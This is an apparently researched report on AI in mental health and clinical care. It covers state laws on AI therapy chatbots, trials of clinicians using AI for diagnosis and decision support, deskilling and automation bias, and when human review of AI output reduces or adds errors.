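A client who sees a therapist for an hour a week spends about 111 other waking hours without one. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* (Kabrel, Stade and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI belongs in those hours, and also in screening, on waiting lists and after treatment ends. At these stages, the alternative to AI is usually no help. In the United States, for example, people can wait up to three months for psychotherapy, and their condition generally worsens in the meantime.

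Kabrel and colleagues propose keeping a clinician or care coordinator responsible for the patient. That person need not watch each conversation but must be able to review what the AI produces. The AI may not make any decision with clinical consequences on its own. Before each session, the therapist might read a summary of what the client did with the software. For patients on a waiting list, an intake coordinator would receive an alert when symptom scores crossed a threshold. Kabrel and colleagues admit that coordinators are often overstretched and badly paid, so without more staff the bottleneck would move to them.

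The rule about decisions is harder to apply than it sounds, because a reply in therapy can itself be a clinical decision. The damage is limited when a patient uses the chatbot between sessions. If the woman's therapist reads on Thursday that she left the bus on Monday and that the chatbot approved, they can talk about it and try again. Someone on a waiting list has no session coming up, so the same mistake could go on for weeks without setting off an alert. Because people on waiting lists have less supervision despite their greater need, good results between sessions would not establish that a chatbot is safe for them.

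Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's makers, holds a similar view. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), he says that nothing replaces in-person care, but that the US has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for each available provider. He hopes human and software-based therapy can work together.

Some therapists want to keep AI out of conversations with patients entirely. The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which led the campaign for that state's ban, objected to platforms that offered "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. Its *AI regulation in Nevada* presents them as a danger to the public and to the integrity of licensed professionals. In Maine, Amy Kuhn, the sponsor of a similar bill, testified that therapeutic decisions and contact with clients depend on a professional's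 training, experience, judgement and ethics, the Sun Journal reported. Supporters of a ban can also point to five lawsuits, settled in January 2026, by families who blamed chatbots for teenagers' suicides and mental health crises.

The complaint about accountability applies to chatbots that people use alone, but much less to those whose conversations a named therapist reads, so a ban on both needs another reason. An opinion piece in the Sun Journal argues that chatbots lack the perspective and nuance a person brings to the relationship. On alliance questionnaires, Therabot's users reported a bond much like the one clients have with therapists, which is evidence against part of this claim. But the questionnaires measure only how users feel. A strong bond with software might help someone finish her exercises, or it might keep her from seeking out other people.

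Professional interests play a part here, as they do in medicine. Illinois's stated aims in banning AI therapy included protecting the jobs of qualified providers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). The libertarian Reason Foundation objects to such laws, warning in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that they could prematurely deny people a safe and effective treatment. But nobody has yet shown that generative chatbots are safe and effective without supervision. A ban also does little about ChatGPT and similar products, which many people already use for mental health without a clinician's oversight.

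Kabrel and colleagues accept that other software can safely treat patients with very little supervision. They cite Rejoyn, for symptoms of major depression, and reSET-O, for opioid use disorder. A clinician prescribes the program, and the patient then uses it largely unmonitored. Both programs follow fixed protocols, so their developers could test everything a patient would see. But an LLM writes new sentences for each client, and even a large trial covers only a sample of what it may write later, so validation would have to continue after release.

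Advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, reached a similar conclusion at a November 2025 meeting on generative AI for mental health. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee stressed safety monitoring after a product reaches the market, definitions of adverse events that fit AI, and a way to reach a human in a crisis.

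By the summer of 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for mental health, according to the law firm Steptoe. UpDoc's diabetes app is the first cleared product that its maker describes as using patient-facing LLMs. The language model talks with the patient, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. A therapy chatbot could not easily copy this design, because the conversation itself would have to be fixed in advance.

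### Illinois's law, clause by clause

In August 2025 Illinois enacted the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect when it was signed. The Act is the clearest statutory version of the adjunct model, though in places it is stricter than the model.

Section 10 defines therapeutic communication as any interaction in a clinical or professional setting intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. This includes reflecting a client's feelings and offering reassurance. The reply about the bus would be therapeutic communication if a therapist's own chatbot sent it, even though it contains no advice.

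The same section sorts a therapist's other work into two groups. Administrative support covers scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. Supplementary support covers keeping records and notes, analysing anonymised data, and finding outside resources or referrals.

The Act also defines "licensed professional" to include psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses, but not physicians. Its limits on how licensed professionals use AI therefore do not apply to psychiatrists. Another clause allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Read literally, the Act would therefore bar psychiatrists from giving psychotherapy, which legislators can hardly have intended.

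Section 15 allows a licensed professional to use AI for administrative and supplementary support if she takes full responsibility for every interaction, output and use of data. When a session is recorded or transcribed, the client must first receive written notice and agree. Accepting general terms of use does not count as agreement.

Section 20 applies first to everyone. No person or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The section then forbids licensed professionals to let AI do any of the following:

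- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The rule on treatment plans only requires prior review by the therapist. The rule on direct interaction is much stricter because it makes no exception for supervision. A therapist may not let a chatbot coach a client, even if she watches every line as it appears. The ban on detecting emotions also applies to her private use of AI. Software that marked the anxious moments in a recording would violate it, even if nobody else ever saw the marks. Either ban would prevent a therapist in Illinois from using Limbic Care as the NHS does.

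Section 25 protects the confidentiality of records and communications. Under section 30, the state's licensing department may investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, depending partly on the harm done. Section 35 exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

The self-help exemption makes the law uneven, because a therapist may not let a chatbot comfort her client even under her supervision, while a company that sells much the same software as self-help can at least argue that the Act does not apply. The Act also has no exemption for research, so a licensed therapist in Illinois who supervised a trial like Therabot's would risk breaking the rule on direct interaction. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited exemption for clinical research.

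### Six other states

Nevada acted two months before Illinois and aimed more directly at vendors. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 2025, bans anyone from making available an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it, with a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation. A general chatbot that people use for comfort may fall outside this ban, but its maker still cannot claim that it can provide such care. Nevada's restrictions on providers cover psychiatrists, unlike those in Illinois. Providers may use AI only for administrative work, which includes managing session notes, and must check the accuracy of those notes themselves. Public schools may not use AI to perform a counsellor's mental health duties.

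Maine and Vermont reserve therapy to professionals much as Illinois does, but both make exceptions for research. Maine's governor signed its law on 13 April 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's *LD 2082* (2026). The law also exempts tools that certain federal health authorities have authorised, according to the law firm Orrick. Vermont's exemption covers services within research that an ethics or privacy board has approved, according to Digital Health Insights.

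A Tennessee law prohibits AI systems from representing themselves as qualified mental health professionals and lets individuals sue, according to AI Law Wiki. A Colorado law restricts how therapists may use AI. It also bars anyone from advertising software as providing psychotherapy or suggesting that therapist confidentiality protects what users tell it. Holland & Knight and Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) both overstate these laws when they list the two states among those that prohibited AI therapy chatbots that year.

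Colorado is more permissive than Illinois about supervised AI. It allows a chatbot to join therapeutic communication if the therapist and client are both actively participating at the same time. Except in research, reviewing treatment conversations only afterwards, as Therabot's clinicians seem to have done, is not enough. The law also exempts tools that the FDA has authorised for behavioural health, but only if they do not diagnose or treat mental disorders. If the FDA ever authorised a generative chatbot to treat depression, the chatbot would seem not to qualify.

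Rhode Island is the most permissive. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) lets AI communicate therapeutically with a client, without the provider present, if the client has consented and has an established relationship with a provider. AI still may not make independent therapeutic decisions or determine the treatment plan, but a therapist could assign a chatbot for the days between sessions, much as Kabrel and colleagues propose. Illinois makes therapists fully responsible for the software's output, whereas Rhode Island makes them responsible for their clinical judgement and for "reasonable therapeutic oversight" of how the client uses the AI, but not for what the vendor's system produces.

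Under the same bill, a therapist who learns that a client has been using a chatbot on their own may discuss it and offer guidance. The therapist must also explain the chatbot's risks and limits, monitor the client's safety, and intervene when necessary to protect the client.

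## Does AI improve clinicians' own judgement and learning?

The case for the adjunct model depends on clinicians making better decisions with AI than without it. Researchers can test this by marking clinicians' answers to written cases, reviewing their decisions about real patients, or tracking those patients' health. In several randomised trials, clinicians with AI gave better answers to written cases. In a trial in Kenya, expert reviewers also judged the diagnoses recorded by clinicians with AI to be better, but the trial followed more than 9,000 patients and found no clear benefit to their health.

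### Answers to written cases

In an early trial in late 2023, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to complete up to six cases. They randomly assigned half the physicians to use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the whole answer without knowing who had used GPT-4.

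Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the researchers had carefully refined its prompt, while 29 of the 50 physicians had never used such software, had used it only once, or used it less than monthly. Selecting and summarising the facts is also a large part of diagnosing a real patient, and clinicians had already done this for each case.

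Goh and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested decisions about what a doctor should do next, rather than diagnosis. Ninety-two physicians worked through five cases, and this time those with GPT-4 did better. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial that addressed the prompting problem by having the researchers write the instructions for a custom version of GPT-4. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

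*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, also lists a trial by McDuff and colleagues in which 20 internists suggested up to ten diagnoses for difficult published cases. The four trials used different scales, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
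| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, list of diagnoses | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, diagnosis | 75% | 82–85% | Not significantly different from clinicians with AI |

Clinicians scored higher with AI in every row, though the difference in the first trial could easily be due to chance. Clinicians using AI didn't clearly beat the AI working alone in any row. The models have also improved since then. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites a 2026 study in *Science* by P. G. Brodeur and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o1 scored 97% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians. That study tested the model alone, so it didn't measure how much the improved model would help a doctor who used it.

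### Why a doctor with AI can do worse than the AI

A meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies found a similar pattern. Clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone, according to the physician Rajiva Gupta in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which attributes the analysis to Liu and colleagues, also reports that teams outperformed both less often than expected. The seven-point figure is an average over many different tasks, so it is a poor guide to how much a particular clinic would gain.

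A team does worse than its better member when it resolves disagreements badly. Suppose a doctor and an AI assess the same 100 patients. Both are right about 70 of them, only the AI is right about 20, only the doctor is right about 6, and neither is right about the other 4. Alone, the AI gets 90 right and the doctor gets 76. If she always picked the right answer when they disagreed, they would get 96 right. If she picks the right answer in only half of the disagreements, they get 83, more than she gets alone but fewer than the AI does.

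Like the supervising doctor in Emanuel's argument, she improves on the AI only if the wrong answers she corrects outnumber the right answers she rejects. In the example, even if she keeps all her own correct answers, she does better than the AI only if she accepts its answer in more than 14 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, described in Medical Economics, fits this account. Adding AI improved results when people alone did better than the AI alone, but adding a person worsened results when the AI was better. Only some of the experiments, at least 20, were in medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors using LLMs did not consistently outperform AI alone.

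The disagreements are also the reason to have teams. An international group led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that combining human and AI diagnoses gave the most accurate results, because people and models make different mistakes, according to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. The 96 in the example is this kind of combined result. A doctor who has to settle each disagreement herself will usually benefit less from the combination.

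Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, hypothesizes that Goh and colleagues' physicians gained so little partly because a diagnosis is hard to check. In mammography, software marks a spot on the image and the radiologist can look at it again, but to check a proposed diagnosis, a doctor must do much of the reasoning she would need to reach one herself. Goh and colleagues did not measure why their physicians gained so little.

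Doctors may also reject good advice because they distrust the software, which is the opposite of automation bias. Epocrates reports that this aversion appeared in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and was strongest among experts. How the software presents its advice also seems to matter. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the case passed from one to the other.

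None of this means a clinic should withhold AI from its doctors. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question for practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. That is the right comparison for a clinic whose doctors will make the decisions anyway, and on written cases physicians with AI mostly do better. Emanuel and his co-authors ask whether the doctor should decide at all, so the comparison with AI alone matters more to them.

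### What MIRA's result leaves open

Some of the most striking evidence for AI working alone comes from MIRA, an AI agent that operates inside a simulated medical record. It can question a patient, order and interpret tests, prescribe drugs and schedule operations. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA on records from patients admitted to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. A second AI program played each patient, using the history in the record.

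MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases. Working with the same simulated patients and records, four board-certified physicians were correct 78.1% of the time, and a group of four residents and two board-certified physicians 71.1%. MIRA also followed treatment guidelines more closely. None of the physicians used MIRA, so the experiment did not test whether it would improve a doctor's decisions or whether a doctor would catch its mistakes.

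The choice of cases also limits the result. Every patient in the comparison had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia, and was ill enough to be in hospital. An emergency doctor also sees people with harmless stomach aches and has to send most of them home. In a separate test that included patients fit for discharge, MIRA missed nobody who needed admission, but it would have admitted 30% of the patients with a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) who could have gone home.

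Ferber and colleagues also kept only admissions in which the emergency department's diagnosis matched the one at discharge. This was reasonable, because they wanted cases solvable with information from the first 24 hours. But it excluded patients whom the original doctors had misjudged at first, for whom a second opinion would be most valuable.

The physicians may also have worked differently than they would have on a ward. The board-certified group ordered 28.3% of the blood tests in the original records, and MIRA ordered 51.1%. Some of MIRA's advantage may therefore come from ordering more tests, which in the simulation cost nothing and required nobody to draw blood. Topol adds in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that the data were clean and complete, whereas real patients bring incomplete and conflicting information. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying models may have been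 trained on these records, which are available to registered researchers, but think it unlikely.

### Better records in Kenya, but no clear gain in health

Two studies from Kenya tested the adjunct model in ordinary clinics. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see patients on their own. Penda and OpenAI built AI Consult, a tool that reads the officer's notes during the visit and offers advice unprompted. The most serious warnings appear as red alerts. The officer can ignore them, and the patient never sees the screen.

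The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), by Robert Korom of Penda Health and colleagues, covered about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and all those surveyed thought it improved the care they gave. The study was a quality-improvement project run by organisations with an interest in its success. It counted errors but did not establish how much better patients fared.

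*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) then tested AI Consult in a randomised trial. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. It randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the AI in one visit could still use it in a later visit without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

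Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reverses the direction because clinics contributed patients to the two groups in different proportions. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

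Expert reviewers also examined the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Agweyu and colleagues count this as strong evidence of better care. But the experts judged what officers had written, and the tool also made notes more complete, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The team found no clear difference in specific decisions such as antibiotic use for fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure, or the diagnosis of malnutrition in children.

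Better decisions could have improved patients' health without the trial detecting it. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Two weeks was also too short for some benefits to appear. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If she had missed it, the child might have seemed well for the next 14 days, and a trial like this one would have recorded no failure.

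Officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. If officers had trusted the tool more, it might have done more good, but they would also have acted on more of its errors.

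Nobody attributed any of the trial's six deaths or 27 hospital admissions to AI Consult, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and admissions would require a trial of more than 100,000 patients. The results also don't transfer easily to the United States, where physicians train for much longer and patients have different illnesses.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI decision support and found that it improved decisions in some settings but not others, often for unclear reasons.

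The evidence is stronger for software that reads images. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers helps only if those cancers would have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. These were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

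### Polish colonoscopies after AI

Colonoscopy is an example of a clear benefit of AI and also the source of the best-known warning about it. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of quality is the share of patients in whom they find at least one. According to Sánchez, software that highlights suspicious tissue on the screen raised this share from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial of 685 patients.

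He also describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of what happens when the software is off. It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The link with AI exposure persisted after adjustment for other factors.

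Deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on AI, is the most obvious explanation for the drop in detection, but the study could not rule out others. It did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and it had no comparison group of centres without AI. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the centres may have changed in some other way. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability that takes years to build. The doctors may instead have grown used to a prompt and searched less carefully without it. That would still harm patients, but the doctors could probably correct this habit faster than they could relearn a lost skill. The study did not test whether detection recovered.

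Even if clinicians lose some skill, the benefit of AI may be larger. As a rough illustration, suppose that AI raises adenoma detection by 9 percentage points when it is on, close to the gain in another trial that Sánchez cites, and that reliance on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. A clinic would then find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than 40% of its procedures. Patients examined while the software was down would still be worse off than before the clinic adopted AI. A hospital that expects to use AI almost all the time can accept more of this risk than one whose doctors also work without it.

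### Learning with AI

Relying on AI may cause experienced doctors to lose skills and prevent trainees from acquiring them. The trials of written cases can't detect the effect on trainees. Residents in the first trial by Goh and colleagues scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but the 76% measures only what they could do while using it. To measure what trainees learn, researchers would have to give some of them AI for several months and then test all of them without it.

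Sánchez's search covered both trainee and practising physicians, but the only direct evidence it found on how doctors perform unaided after exposure to AI was the Polish study, whose doctors were all experienced. The Kenyan trial did not test its officers without AI Consult afterwards. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on the tool could erode skills, and call for research into designs that would strengthen clinicians' reasoning instead.

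AI could also help students practise taking histories. Actors who play patients are expensive, and the simulated patients that Ferber and colleagues built for MIRA suggest that software could do the job. When the researchers reworded a question, the answers agreed 99.4% of the time, and the software never revealed the diagnosis too early, despite 880 attempts to trick it into doing so. But the simulated patients were probably more coherent than real ones, who ramble, forget and contradict themselves. A student who practised only on the software might learn which questions to ask but not how to get an answer from a frightened or confused person.

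AI-generated teaching material needs checking too. Sánchez reports that experts assessed GPT-4's summaries of 184 diseases, each covering who gets the disease, how it develops and how it presents. They considered 56% good enough for teaching, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. Newer models may do better, but students would still struggle to notice what a summary leaves out, so a teacher should review it first.

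Feedback on a resident's own cases may be more useful than summaries, provided she has already made her own diagnosis. If she reads the AI's list of diagnoses before she examines a man with dizziness, she may never practise working out the causes herself. If she writes her own list first, the AI's answer shows her what she missed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians did about as well when the AI gave its opinion second as when it gave it first. A teaching hospital could therefore require residents to commit to a diagnosis before they consult the AI, probably with little loss of accuracy.

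## Do clinicians catch the AI's errors?

Every supervised arrangement in the refill example depends on a clinician noticing when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested this by planting errors and counting how many of them clinicians find. In the test closest to everyday office work, primary care doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty replies to patients.

### Why careful readers miss mistakes

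*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and in an error of omission, she fails to act because the AI did not prompt her. A doctor makes an error of commission if she switches the dizzy man's tablets because the AI invented a drug interaction. She makes an error of omission if she sends him a refill notice and doesn't address his dizziness because the draft ignored it. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, omissions from a draft are especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what isn't there.

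Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the service's mammograms showed cancer, and its radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to dismiss doubtful findings.

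Clinicians who review a good AI's work are in much the same position. Reading mammograms is different from reviewing text, but research on automation points the same way. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable.

An LLM's fluency may add to the problem. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

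Time pressure and volume of work also affect whether clinicians catch errors. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. All three could apply to a doctor answering messages in the evening. AI can also give clinicians more to review. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system where the software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response.

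### Physicians given faulty advice

In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half were offered error-free recommendations from GPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% in the error-free group and 73.3% in the group given errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

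The average understates the harm from a single bad recommendation, because three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three, the faulty advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the others. But a doctor would rarely meet errors in half her cases. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it can be, because incorrect AI advice pushed their diagnostic accuracy below its level without AI.

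Experience gives some protection against the AI's errors. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

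Doctors accepted machine errors in real patients long before LLMs. Software that interprets electrocardiograms sometimes reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in people who don't have it. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted this wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. They caught the rest, perhaps because doctors can read the tracing themselves.

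A system may also work well for months and then begin to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice. They told 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students that an AI could classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with 96% accuracy. Participants then judged four blocks of ten recordings. The AI classified 90% of the recordings correctly in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth.

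Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. From the second block on, they were less accurate with the AI than half of them had been when they first answered without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly. The AI's decline was faster than most real failures would be, but a slower one might have been harder to notice.

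### Doctors checking replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts were faulty:

- one misspelled the name of a medicine;
- one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

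PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor corrected all four, and only five flagged the problem with the sick child. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least one doctor in five edited the draft and still left the error in. A clinic therefore can't treat an edit as proof that someone checked the content.

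Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. They may have read less carefully than usual because no real patient could come to harm. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and such frequent errors should be easier to catch than the rarer errors of a good system.

Doctors in real clinics discard many drafts, so the errors in those drafts don't matter. In a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but only about a quarter of the 919 kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. The New York health system used 19.4% of its drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live pilots, and clinicians had to edit nearly every draft they used.

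Low use of AI drafts doesn't show that doctors catch errors, since they may reject a draft for its length or tone without noticing that it is wrong. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real conversations found AI replies often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included inaccurate medical details. As drafts improve, doctors will probably keep more of the text and read it less closely.

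How much AI-written clinical notes are edited depends heavily on the physician. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words. These figures measure editing, not accuracy, so a lightly edited note may have been good to begin with. Still, *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* rightly warns that formal responsibility for checking a note is not the same as effective oversight.

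Review can work well when errors are easy to recognize. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors were common, a misheard word often looks wrong on the page, and a doctor who was in the room knows what the note should say. These advantages don't help much when she reviews a plausible AI-drafted reply to a patient she hasn't seen.

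### When review adds more errors than it removes

The three rates behind Emanuel's argument also determine how many errors remain after review. If *e* is again the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she spoils, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors but spoils 2% of correct outputs could lower or raise the error rate, depending on how often the AI errs. If the AI errs 8% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 80 errors. She misses 32 and introduces about 18, so the error rate falls to about 5.0%. If the AI errs only 2% of the time, she misses 8 of its 20 errors and introduces nearly 20 new ones, so the error rate rises to about 2.8%.

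Rearranging the earlier condition gives the break-even point directly. Review helps only when

*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

This reviewer's break-even point is about 3.2%. If she caught only a third of the errors, as in the study of replies to patients, it would rise to about 5.7%.

| AI's error rate | After review, if she catches 60% | After review, if she catches one third |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5.0% | 7.2% |
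| 4% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

*Both columns assume that she spoils 2% of correct outputs.*

The 2% is invented, and planted-error studies seldom report how often clinicians reject correct AI output. The first block of Schlicker and colleagues' study gives a rough lower limit. The AI was wrong about one recording in ten, but participants who had its help were wrong about nearly two in ten. Even if they all accepted the AI's one wrong answer, they must have rejected at least 9.5% of its correct ones. But faint heart sounds are hard to classify, and a doctor editing a message about a refill probably makes far fewer correct drafts wrong.

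A better AI would not necessarily solve this. People rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but less than its reliability warrants, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*.

The formula counts every error equally, so it can make review look worse than it is. Suppose each error the doctor catches would have done ten times as much harm as each one she introduces. With the same 60% and 2%, her review would reduce total harm whenever the AI erred more than about 0.3% of the time. A clinic might reasonably keep prior review for messages about blood thinners and drop it for messages about parking, even if the AI were equally accurate at both.

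The formula can also overstate the benefit of review, because *d* is unlikely to stay at 60% as errors become rarer. If it fell to 40% when the AI erred 2% of the time, the final error rate would be about 3.2% instead of 2.8%. The share of correct outputs she spoils might also fall, since a reviewer who expects no errors changes less. In Evans and colleagues' study, false alarms were less frequent when cancers were rare (20% compared with 27%), though the difference could be due to chance. A clinic that measures its reviewers' performance with one model should therefore measure it again after the vendor installs a better one.

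### What might make review work better

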